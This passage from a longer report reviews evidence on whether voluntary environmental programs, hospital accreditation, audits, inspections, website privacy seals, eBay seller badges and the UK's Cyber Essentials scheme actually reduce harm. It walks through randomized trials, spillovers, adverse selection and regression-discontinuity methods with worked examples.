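Morgenstern and Pizer edited a 2007 book of seven case studies of voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarized it in the magazine Resources. Estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 percent, with the highest estimate for 33/50, whose effect later studies dispute. Estimates for the energy programs were all below 10 percent and typically near 5. Energy costs money, so firms already had a reason to save it without a program.

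Stronger incentives affected which firms joined more than how members behaved. Denmark refunded nearly all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that agreed to complete verified energy audits and carry out the measures that would pay for themselves quickly enough. Firms that broke the agreement had to return the whole refund, but estimated reductions were still only 2 to 8 percent. German industry promised cuts in 1995 with no reward or threat, and its cement makers kept improving fuel efficiency at about the same pace as in the previous two decades.

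A program's total effect depends on how many members it has as well as on the average effect per member, as Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese explain in a 2009 review. A program that cuts harm by 5 percent among firms responsible for a tenth of it reduces the total by 0.5 percent. Britain's climate agreements covered nearly all eligible sites and almost 44 percent of industrial emissions, so a 5 percent cut at those sites would have reduced industrial emissions by about 2.2 percent. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of sites that might have joined.

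Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies in 2008 and found that, overall, participants did no better than non-participants. Results were worst for programs in which firms monitored themselves. Darnall suggested in *Study* (Environmental Protection, 2008) that firms outside a program may set themselves harder goals. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. If the studies compared growing members with shrinking non-members, the pooled estimate would still be biased, despite its smaller margin of error.

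In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed a broader set of programs and judged that they work best when the government checks members' claims and mandatory rules are a real threat. They cited Chile, where researchers attributed the success of agreements with industry to clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and sanctions. The researchers also credited the country's relatively strong environmental regulation, which would have pushed firms to improve anyway.

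The programs in this section don't line up neatly with the amount of checking:

| Program | Check on members | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | Members' own reports | No clear change in fuel spending; electricity spending up 3–5%, then no difference |
| 1605(b), manufacturers | Members' own reports | Electricity spending down 4–8% |
| 1605(b), power companies | Members' own reports | No significant change in carbon intensity |
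| Sustainable Slopes | None | No difference from non-members |
| Danish energy agreements | Verified audits; rebate repaid on failure | Reductions of 2–8% |
| Forest Stewardship Council, Mexico | Outside audits | No detectable change in deforestation |
| Certified palm oil, Indonesia | Outside audits | Forest loss down 33%; no detectable change in fires or on peat |

Even a clear pattern across programs would be hard to interpret, because audits and sanctions weren't assigned to programs at random. Governments can demand them when they can offer to waive a tax or threaten to pass a law, and the tax or threatened law also affects firms that never join. Griffiths and colleagues report a study of another EPA program, the Strategic Goals Program, in which the threat of regulation helped explain emission cuts among both participants and non-participants. Tough entry rules also affect which firms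 join. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programs with the largest benefits set the hardest conditions and attract the fewest members. Those members may be firms that could already meet the conditions.

Only about a dozen programs have been studied well, and they differ in pollutant, country and decade, so no statistical adjustment will isolate the effect of an audit. A better test is to compare one program before and after it changes a single rule. When Responsible Care made audits compulsory, researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents, although they could not rule out a modest one. The case for outside audits and sanctions therefore rests more on common sense, and on what companies did under 1605(b) when nobody checked, than on measured reductions in harm.

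### When non-members copy members

Defenders of these programs can reasonably argue that the small effects understate the benefits. Every study above, except the analysis of Ohio's letters, measures how much more members improved than non-members. If a program teaches the whole industry a cleaner method, or makes a dirty practice embarrassing for everyone, non-members improve too, and the comparison misses that benefit, which economists call a spillover.

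Boyd and Manson (2011), in *Attributing Benefits to Voluntary Programs in EPA's Office of Resource Conservation*, point out that many programs exist to spread know-how through guides, conferences and published success stories. Firms tend to spend too little on developing such knowledge because competitors can copy it. A program that pays to develop the knowledge and gives it away succeeds when firms outside the program use it.

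Suppose an industry has 20 members and 80 non-members, and each would have released 100 tons of a pollutant without the program. Members cut their releases to 90 tons. Non-members hear how it was done and get down to 94. Difference-in-differences gives

$$(90-100)-(94-100)=-4$$

The program actually cuts 10 tons at each member firm, but a researcher would credit it with 4 tons at each of 20 firms, or 80 tons in all. The actual reduction is 20 × 10 + 80 × 6 = 680 tons. If non-members had copied everything and also reached 90 tons, the estimate would have been zero and the true reduction 1,000 tons.

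Careful matching can make this worse. Climate Wise members were about 1 percent of the plants in the census, and the researchers compared them with the non-members that resembled them most. Those non-members were also the most likely to share suppliers, consultants and trade conferences with members, and so to have copied them.

The problem with this argument is that it can be used to defend any program. Suppose a cheaper solvent cut every firm's releases by 6 tons, and the program cut members' releases by another 4. The data would still show 90 tons for members and 94 for the rest, but the program would have prevented 80 tons of releases rather than 680. Small estimates are therefore consistent with both large spillovers and a program that did very little.

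To tell these explanations apart, researchers need firms that the program could not have reached. If it ran in only some regions, and similar firms elsewhere stayed at 100 tons, then copying would be a good explanation for the fall to 94. If the firms elsewhere also fell to 94, the solvent caused the fall. A study could also follow one recognizable practice that the program taught, and see whether it appeared first at members, then at non-members that shared a supplier or had hired a member's engineers, and later or never at isolated firms. Differences in timing would count too, since a program can be valuable if it gets firms to do sooner what they would have done eventually.

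Linda Bui and Samuel Kapon came close to the regional test in 2012 by comparing American states with and without pollution prevention programs. They compared all reporting plants in a state, so the measured effect included any copying between plants in the same state. According to Griffiths and colleagues, they found that the programs reduced the average plant's yearly toxic releases by 10 to 15 percent. In an earlier version, presented at the EPA workshop, Bui estimated the reduction at 3 to 9 percent and suggested that states that started late had learned from those that started first.

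Those figures are larger than most estimates for members alone, which is what we would expect if spillovers mattered. But states choose their programs much as firms do, and a state that adopts one may also be tightening its other rules. The programs also dealt with toxic chemicals, which may be easier to cut than energy use. And Bui acknowledged at the workshop that the programs might have changed what plants reported rather than what they released. Coglianese and Nash, in their 2016 review, dismiss spillovers as weak at best. The state results make that conclusion less certain, but they don't justify crediting every disappointing program with spillovers.

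Spillovers can also be harmful, in which case the usual comparison overstates the program's benefit. If the 20 members get down to 90 tons by passing their dirtiest orders to the 80 non-members, each non-member's releases rise by 2.5 tons. The comparison then gives an estimated cut of 12.5 tons per member, even though total pollution has not changed. Anyone who credits the program with improvements at firms that copied the members should therefore measure the whole industry's harm, including any that the members moved elsewhere.

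## Hospitals, clinics and factory auditors: lotteries and surprise inspections

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal signed a contract to put 29 of its public hospitals through accreditation, the health sector's term for certifying a whole organization. The province let researchers randomly choose which of 20 hospitals would start at once and which would wait about two years. Researchers who study palm oil or power companies have to work out why some firms joined and others didn't, but here the researchers knew that the hospitals that went first had been chosen at random.

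Trials like this are rare. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, accepted only two studies in its first review of the subject, according to *Accreditation in general practice in Denmark* (Andersen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017). The South African trial was one of them.

### What drawing lots achieves

Let Z = 1 for organizations that the lottery picks to start now and Z = 0 for the ones that wait. The draw takes no account of how safe an organization is, so on average the two groups would have done equally well without the program:

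$$E[Y(0)\mid Z=1]=E[Y(0)\mid Z=0]$$

Matching and difference-in-differences must assume something like this equation, while a lottery makes the equation true, even for traits nobody recorded, such as a reactor's age or a manager's temper.

"On average" means across all possible draws, and a single draw can be lopsided. If 10 of 20 hospitals are badly run, there is an 18 percent chance that seven or more of those 10 end up in the same group. With 200 hospitals, 100 of them badly run, a 70–30 split would almost never happen. The South African researchers reduced the risk by drawing separately within four size bands, so that the biggest hospitals could not all end up in one group.

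### Higher scores in KwaZulu-Natal, and no clear change in care

The accreditor, COHSASA, checks about 6,000 criteria, from infection control to laundry. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports that hospitals in the program raised their average score from 48 to 78 percent, while the waiting hospitals stayed at 43. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 23 to 37. On 424 criteria that COHSASA considered critical, compliance rose from 38 to 76 percent in the program and from 37 to 38 percent outside it.

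Some of this gain came from hospitals knowing what they would be graded on. Hospitals in the program got the standards, a report on their failings and help from facilitators, while the others weren't shown the standards. The graders also differed, since the accreditor's outside surveyors did the final check at the program's hospitals and its own staff did it at the rest. Still, 30 points is a large gain, and the program clearly got hospitals to do much of what the accreditor asked.

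A separate research team measured eight aspects of care that the accreditor did not score directly. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the program had no effect.

| Score out of 100 | In the program, first and second visit | Waiting, first and second visit | Difference in change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' view of the hospital | 59.3 → 60.8 | 60.8 → 56.5 | +5.7 | 0.03 |
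| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 → 91.5 | 87.0 → 90.1 | +1.5 | 0.48 |
| Patients' medication education | 42.9 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 40.0 | +1.7 | 0.40 |
| Finding medical records | 85.4 → 77.5 | 79.4 → 68.4 | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Completeness of records | 47.1 → 49.1 | 48.6 → 44.9 | +5.7 | 0.11 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | 70.2 → 72.7 | 65.2 → 69.6 | −1.9 | 0.49 |
| Labels on ward medicines | 66.0 → 81.8 | 45.6 → 49.6 | +11.8 | 0.11 |
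| Sanitation | 59.7 → 62.8 | 50.2 → 55.7 | −2.4 | 0.64 |

Only the nurses' view improved significantly, and it is the most subjective measure. If the program had no effect and the eight measures were independent, there would still be a 22 percent chance of at least one result that strong.

The program may have had effects that don't show in the other seven rows, partly because of the timing. The first visit came ten months after the accreditor's baseline survey at the program's hospitals, so any early improvement was counted as part of the starting point. Salmon and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the groups looked similar at that visit except on medicine labels and sanitation. But early improvement would produce exceptions like these. Nobody measured labels before the program started, so there is no way to tell whether the 20-point lead on labels came from the program's first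 ten months or from the lottery picking hospitals with better pharmacies.

The second visit came about nine months after the first because the waiting hospitals were eager to start. The accreditor's chief executive, Stuart Whittaker, and two co-authors blamed the weak results on this timetable and on poor data collection. Whittaker had an obvious interest in that explanation, though he was right about the timetable.

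The trial also can't show whether accreditation saves lives. The team had planned to count newborn deaths but dropped the measure because some hospitals reported that babies had been transferred when their own records listed them as dead. It also dropped surgical infections, because only nine of the hospitals performed surgery regularly and many of their records were incomplete.

Studies without a lottery report more favorable results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and 5 reported none. Some found lower death rates at hospitals that complied better with the standards. Selection could explain that, because well-run hospitals would probably comply better and have lower death rates anyway.

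### Keeping everyone in the group they drew

Only one of the ten hospitals in the program reached full accreditation before the study closed, and two more got an intermediate grade. Measuring the certificate's effect by comparing only the accredited hospital with the ten that waited would bring back the selection that the lottery had removed, because that hospital was presumably among the best run to begin with.

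The remedy is to compare all the hospitals picked to enter the program with all those picked to wait, whatever they did afterwards. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of entering the program, including for hospitals that never finished it, which is the effect a health ministry would be paying for. Salmon and colleagues mostly did this, but one very large hospital postponed its final survey, so its final compliance score is missing. If it postponed because it was doing badly, the 30-point estimate is somewhat too high.

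### Why twenty hospitals are still only twenty

The researchers interviewed more than 900 nurses and about 950 patients in each round. These interviews provide less information than their number suggests, because patients in the same hospital share its doctors, budget and plumbing. The fiftieth patient in a hospital therefore adds little to the first forty-nine. The lottery also assigned whole hospitals, so all the patients in a hospital were in the same group.

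With k hospitals and m patients in each, the data are worth about as much as this number of unrelated patients:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. If ρ = 0.1, a sample of 50 patients from each of 20 hospitals gives as much information as about 170 independent patients, even though it contains 1,000. Interviewing ten times as many patients at the same hospitals raises this effective sample size only to 196, and no number of patients at those hospitals can raise it above 200. Doubling the number of hospitals, with 50 patients in each, raises it to about 340.

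One hospital can therefore distort a whole group's result. In the South African program, the share of expired medicines on the wards doubled from 6 to 12 percent because 58 percent had expired at a single hospital. At the other nine, the share was around 7 percent. Salmon and colleagues had calculated that three hospitals per group would be enough, but only to detect a 25-point rise in compliance scores. Even the large difference in medicine labeling was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly 3 points worse to 27 points better.

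### Denmark draws lots for its family doctors

Denmark's lottery covered far more units. The country made accreditation compulsory for its 1,922 general practices and spread the visits over 2016 to 2018. On September 22, 2014, two staff members of the national accreditor, IKAS, drew the country's municipalities from a pot, region by region. Practices in the municipalities drawn first had their visits in 2016, the next third in 2017 and the last third in 2018.

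A staggered rollout like this is often the easiest kind of trial to get a government to accept, because everyone is eventually included and someone has to go last anyway. Andersen and colleagues planned to compare the 604 practices in the 2016 group with the 648 in the 2018 group. They left out the 2017 group because each practice learned its date a year ahead and would probably start preparing then. The early notice also shortens the period in which the groups can be compared, since the 2018 group had been notified by some point in 2017. After 2018, there was no group left to compare with.

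The planned outcomes came from national registers rather than from the doctors. The main one was the number of drugs prescribed to patients over 65, since older people who take many drugs are more likely to be harmed by them. Deaths were a secondary outcome. For patient-safety incidents, the researchers decided to record only whether a practice had reported any, because accreditation might lead practices to report more incidents even as it prevented some.

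The lottery drew municipalities, of which Denmark has only 98, and about two-thirds of them supplied the trial's two groups. The protocol treats each of the 1,252 practices as a cluster, but if doctors in the same municipality have similar habits, the trial is less precise than the number of practices suggests.

Published results from the lottery have shown no clear benefits. Riisgaard, Waldorff and colleagues (2020), in *Does accreditation of general practice promote patient-reported quality of care?*, found no clear improvement in the quality of care that patients reported. Pedersen, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Does accreditation affect the job satisfaction of general practitioners?*, surveyed 846 doctors three times and found no evidence that accreditation changed their job satisfaction, although many of them disliked it. Doctors who saw accreditation as a tool of outside control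 were less satisfied, but dissatisfied doctors may be quicker to see it that way. The lottery can't rule this out because it randomized when doctors went through accreditation, not what they thought of it.

The scheme may have been too lenient to have much effect. According to *What GPs do to meet accreditation standards*, only 1.2 percent of clinics failed to become accredited, and the changes that clinics made varied widely. Interviews at 11 clinics for *Experiences of accreditation impact in general practice* found the same variation, along with complaints about the workload. *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation* reports that Denmark ended the program after one round and replaced it with groups in which doctors review quality together. The trial can't show what effect a second or third visit would have had.

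### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomized just one part of the process, the independence of the auditor.

The state already required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI companies generally do, and an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative at about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

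Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, when 59 percent actually did. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile of emissions, a modest but worthwhile improvement.

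The reform reduced real emissions, but reported violations rose because the auditors had stopped lying. Anyone judging the reform by the auditors' reports alone would have concluded that it made pollution worse. Duflo and colleagues could tell what had happened only because they took their own measurements at both groups of plants.

The trial changed how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and how their work was re-checked all at once, so it isn't clear which of these changes mattered. A certifier that copied only the central pool might see much less improvement. Every plant in the study had an audit, so the trial compares honest audits with dishonest ones and can't measure the effect of auditing itself.

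The larger obstacle to applying these results to voluntary schemes is that the audits were compulsory. A Gujarat plant with a strict auditor had to accept the audit, and the regulator could punish it for bad readings. A firm in a voluntary scheme can leave or switch to a less strict certifier, so honest auditing might reduce membership rather than harm. Even so, this is the best evidence in the literature that an outside check can reduce harm, provided the firm doesn't control the checker.

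### Random inspections at dangerous workplaces

California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some firms in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, with no discernible effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

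The same researchers later studied a federal program, described in Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Rates that high tend to fall even without an inspection (regression to the mean), but the lottery drew both groups from the same list, so the expected fall is the same in each and doesn't bias the comparison. The researchers estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent.

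Government inspectors can impose fines and order repairs, which certifiers can't, so these results are probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of a certifier's audit than to a forecast of it. They also make it look even less likely that Responsible Care, which had no outside inspectors at the time, caused the 69 percent fall in accidents that one study credited to it.

### The week the inspectors come

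The Joint Commission, a private body whose inspectors arrive unannounced, accredits most American hospitals. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague of what happens to patients during those visits. They compared older patients on Medicare, the public insurance program, who arrived during an inspection week with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

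Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Across the roughly 245,000 patients admitted during inspections, that is about 290 fewer deaths, with an interval from about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

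Patients weren't randomly assigned to inspection dates, but they couldn't have timed emergencies such as heart attacks around a visit that the hospital itself couldn't predict. The number and type of patients stayed about the same during inspections, so hospitals probably weren't turning away difficult cases. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes they found with the shuffled dates.

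The study compares each hospital with itself, so selection into accreditation plays no part. But this design can't show whether accreditation works, because the hospitals had their certificates, standards and written procedures in all seven weeks. Only the presence of inspectors changed, and the death rate went back up when they left. Barnett compares this to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

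It is unclear what the staff did differently. Infection rates and the standard safety measures did not change significantly. Jena suspects that people concentrated harder and interrupted each other less.

An effect that lasts only a week saves few lives. Suppose a hospital has one inspection week every three years and admits 100,000 patients in that time. About 640 of them arrive during the inspection, and the extra vigilance saves fewer than one. If the hospital could sustain that vigilance for all three years, it would save 120. The benefit of the federal workplace inspections accumulated over five years, perhaps because a guard bolted onto a machine stays there after the inspector leaves.

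The same pattern can mislead evaluators. A certifier that measures harm only while its auditors are in the building will record the firm's best behavior and may mistake it for normal. Researchers need data from ordinary weeks, collected without alerting the staff.

### Running a lottery when firms can say no

None of these trials tested a voluntary scheme. A province enrolled the South African hospitals, Danish law required the doctors to take part, and the factories had no choice about being audited or inspected. The results are therefore useful to a government considering a mandate, but the effect on organizations that choose to join may be different.

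If more firms apply than a certifier can handle, it can draw lots to decide which start now and which start in two years. Comparing the two groups during the wait can help measure whether certification reduces harm. Every firm in the trial applied, so the comparison measures the effect on firms that want to join, as long as the waiting firms actually wait. A firm that has already decided to certify may hire a consultant and begin at once, which would make the program look less effective than it is. The result is not reliable evidence about firms that never applied.

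If there is no queue, researchers can randomize an offer instead, such as a free audit or help with the paperwork, and leave the decision to the firm. This is called an encouragement design. Suppose 100 firms get the offer and 100 don't, and each group contains this mixture:

| Invented example | Firms in each group | Incidents per million uses, if certified | Incidents per million uses, if not |
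|---|---|---|---|
| Would join anyway | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Join only with the offer | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| Never join | 50 | – | 10 |

With the offer, 50 firms join and the whole group averages 7.7 incidents per million. Without it, 10 join and the average is 8.5. The offer persuaded 40 extra firms in every 100, so the calculation is the one that researchers tried on EPA's 33/50 letters:

$$\frac{7.7-8.5}{0.50-0.10}=-2$$

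That is the correct answer for the 40 firms that the offer persuaded to join. Comparing joiners with non-joiners within the group that got the offer would give 5.4 against 10, a gap of 4.6, which is more than twice the true effect.

Unlike EPA's early letters, a random offer doesn't single out the largest polluters. But the offer must still affect harm only by getting firms to join. A discount on the audit fee is more likely to meet this condition than a free safety consultant, who might also fix problems at firms that never certify.

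The design also requires many firms. Because the offer changes the behavior of only 40 in every 100, the observed difference shrinks from 2 incidents to 0.8, and detecting it takes about six times as many firms as a trial in which every firm follows its lottery assignment. The result applies to firms that a discount can sway, which tend to be those short of money or unsure that the certificate is worth its price. This makes it useful to a government deciding whether to subsidize audits, but less useful to a large company that would pay the full fee anyway.

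## Website seals, seller badges and Cyber Essentials: certification in digital markets

Researchers can often check how an online firm behaves without asking the firm or its auditor. Software can visit half a million websites and record what each one does to its visitors, and marketplaces record every sale and complaint. Data like these showed that one privacy seal attracted less trustworthy websites. They are also suited to comparing firms just above and just below a cutoff, as EPA's ranking of polluters would have allowed in 1991.

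### Why untrustworthy sites wanted a privacy seal

TRUSTe, an American organization, sold privacy seals that websites showed on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs a site offered for download and scan for spyware, and it looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

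| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely to fail as other sites. The software has more chances to find a fault on a complicated site, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference was still statistically significant, though his coefficients imply that members in this group were about one and a half times as likely to fail as non-members.

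TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and had sometimes been too quick to call sites untrustworthy. But SiteAdvisor rated members and non-members in the same way, so harsh ratings alone wouldn't explain the gap between them. A better defense is that the seal and the ratings covered different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or stop it from bundling spyware with its downloads, and visitors probably didn't know that a member could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking a rule.

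Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year and the certifier barely checks applicants. A famous retailer would gain only $5,000 of extra business, because its customers already trust it, so it doesn't apply. An honest but unknown shop would gain $10,000, so it applies. A site that secretly sells its visitors' email addresses also applies, because it earns more from each extra registration and would gain $20,000. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the terms of an offer attract the people the organizer least wants, as when sick people are the most eager to buy health insurance.

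A careful check can reverse this. If the address seller had to give up $30,000 of address sales to pass, it would stay out, while the unknown shop would still join, as in Spence's model. TRUSTe, however, relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it received 3,416 complaints from 2003 on without requiring any member to change anything. It also earned a fee only for the sites it certified.

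Edelman derives a simple test of whether a seal is informative. Seeing it should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

$$P(\text{seal}\mid\text{trustworthy})>P(\text{seal}\mid\text{untrustworthy})$$

In his data, the figure is 0.17 percent on the left and 0.38 percent on the right, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

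If every visitor had known this, sites would have stopped paying for the seal. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so a certifier's reputable early members lend credibility to worse ones that join later. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of its members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4 percent apparently because it covers all members, not only the popular sites. Edelman applied recent ratings to past members because he had none from the earlier years, so the trend assumes that sites don't change.

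BBBOnLine, a rival, evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its members failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with the seven expected if they had failed at the same rate as other sites. That is encouraging, but chance could explain it. Few sites joined, and BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

Edelman rated each site once, so his ratings can't show whether TRUSTe's seal made websites worse after they joined. If the seal changed nobody's conduct, the whole gap of 2.9 percentage points is a selection effect. If TRUSTe persuaded a few members to send less spam, the selection effect is larger than the gap. Some sites may instead have become careless once they had a seal to reassure visitors. Testing each site before and after it joined, along with similar sites that never did, would help separate these explanations.

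The seal may still have caused harm by bringing bad sites more visitors. A study that counts bad sites, rather than the people they harm, misses this.

### Sellers on either side of a cutoff

Marketplaces such as eBay award badges to sellers whose records pass a threshold, so researchers can use a regression discontinuity design. For example, if a marketplace gives a badge to every seller with at least 98 percent trouble-free orders last year, a researcher can compare this year's complaints about sellers just above and just below that threshold.

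| Trouble-free orders last year (invented) | Badge | Complaints per 1,000 orders this year |
|---|---|---|
| 97.0–97.5% | No | 30 |
| 97.5–98.0% | No | 26 |
| 98.0–98.5% | Yes | 18 |
| 98.5–99.0% | Yes | 14 |

With equal numbers of sellers in each band, badge holders average 16 complaints and the others 28. Much of that gap of 12 would exist without the badge, because better sellers get fewer complaints anyway. On each side of the cutoff, complaints fall by 4 from one band to the next. Extending the two lines to exactly 98 percent gives 24 complaints without the badge and 20 with it. With X as last year's record and Y as this year's complaints, the estimated effect is the jump at the cutoff:

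$$\lim_{x\downarrow 98}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow 98}E[Y\mid X=x]=20-24=-4$$

The method assumes that without the badge, complaints would have changed smoothly across the 98 percent cutoff. This is plausible when luck decides which side of the cutoff a seller lands on. One lost parcel can move a seller with 100 orders from 98 percent to 97.

The estimate applies only to sellers near the 98 percent cutoff. A badge might have a much larger effect, or none, on a seller at 90 percent or one with a perfect record. The design also needs many sellers close to the cutoff, because those farther away only help to fit the trend lines on either side.

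Comparing sellers just above and just below a badge's cutoff is unreliable when sellers can control which side they land on. A seller at 97.9 percent, just short of the cutoff, might refund an angry customer to prevent a complaint, or cancel an order that looks likely to go wrong. Suppose the badge has no effect, and there are 100 sellers just below the cutoff and 100 just above. In each group, 40 attentive sellers get 16 complaints per 1,000 orders and 60 careless ones get 26, so both groups average 22. Then the 40 attentive sellers below the cutoff raise their scores above it. The 140 sellers now above it average about 20 complaints, and the 60 left below average 26, so the badge appears to prevent nearly 6 complaints per 1,000 orders.

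Counting the sellers on each side of the cutoff can reveal whether scores were manipulated. Having 60 sellers just below it and 140 just above suggests that some were, and the economist Justin McCrary published a formal test for such bunching in 2008. The pollution readings from the auditors in Gujarat showed a similar pattern, clustering just below the legal limit. Researchers can drop the sellers closest to the cutoff, but they must then extrapolate across the gap. It is better to use a cutoff that nobody knew about when the marketplace recorded the scores.

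Sellers have good reason to push for a badge. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015) compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site with and without the "top rated seller" badge, rather than relying on a cutoff, so differences between products can't explain their result. The badge increased demand, especially where few other sellers had one, where competition was strong, and for sellers with short track records. The study doesn't show that badge holders treated customers any better.

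### When eBay raised the bar

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a change that made eBay's badge harder to earn. It models how a stricter threshold would change the range of quality and prices on offer. Data from hundreds of product categories supported the model.

A stricter threshold can make a badge look better even if no seller changes. Suppose a third of sellers get 5 complaints per 1,000 orders, a third get 15 and a third get 30, and only the worst third lack the badge. Badge holders average 10 and the others 30. If the marketplace raises the bar so that only the best third qualify, the averages become 5 and 22.5. Both averages fall, but customers make as many complaints as before. To find a real improvement, researchers have to follow the same sellers through the change.

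Only some sellers have a reason to respond. In the example, those with 5 complaints keep the badge without doing anything, and those with 30 were never close to earning it. Any extra effort should come mainly from the sellers with 15 complaints, who have lost the badge and might win it back. If they think they can't, they may try less hard than before.

Sellers' effort also depends on what the badge rewards. In 2016 eBay removed most customer reports from its criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do. Hui, Jin and Liu describe the trade-off in *Designing Quality Certificates*: customers care about results, but results depend partly on luck, and sellers may stop trying for a badge that bad luck can take away. After the change, sellers improved on the measures that the new badge rewarded, but customers weren't necessarily happier. Management-system standards such as ISO 14001 involve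 a similar choice between assessing actions and assessing results.

### Tracing the 92 percent

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies that an organization has five basic protections against common online attacks: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, defenses against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organization completes a self-assessment, which an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. Both certificates last a year.

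British ministers have defended Cyber Essentials by saying that certified organizations are 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Feryal Clark, the cybersecurity minister, cited the figure as proof that the scheme improves security in an October 2024 speech published by the UK government.

The figure comes from the scheme's own insurer. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), an announcement by the company that runs the scheme, reported in September 2024 that organizations with the controls had made 92 percent fewer claims. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that oversees the scheme, attributed the figure to "research from insurers" in its annual review (NCSC, 2024). Anne W (2024), an NCSC official, wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the data came from the provider of the free insurance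 included with the certificate. IASME's announcement doesn't give the number of policies or claims, or explain who the uncertified policyholders were.

Earlier figures were lower. NCSC (2022) put the reduction at 60 percent for small and medium-sized firms. The agency's 2023 review put it at 80 percent, according to the government's latest evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). If all three figures measured the same thing, certified firms went from making 40 percent as many claims as other firms to 8 percent as many in about two years, while the five controls barely changed. Small numbers of claims or changes in the comparison groups seem more likely to explain the difference.

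### What a comparison of claims leaves out

The free policy covers UK organizations with a turnover under £20 million and pays out at most £25,000, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. Pye Tait Consulting describe the 80 percent figure as a comparison with organizations that had the same policy but no certificate. If the 92 percent comes from a similar comparison, the uncertified organizations presumably bought their insurance, while the certified ones got it free. Firms that expect an attack, perhaps because they have already had one, are keener to buy insurance. This is adverse selection again, and here it makes certified firms look safer. A firm with a free policy may also forget it has one or decide a claim isn't worth the trouble.

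Many certified firms were probably careful already. When Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without Cyber Essentials, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. People tend to overstate their own diligence on such questions. About 40 percent of smaller organizations told NCSC they were using the controls for the first time, but the majority may have had them already.

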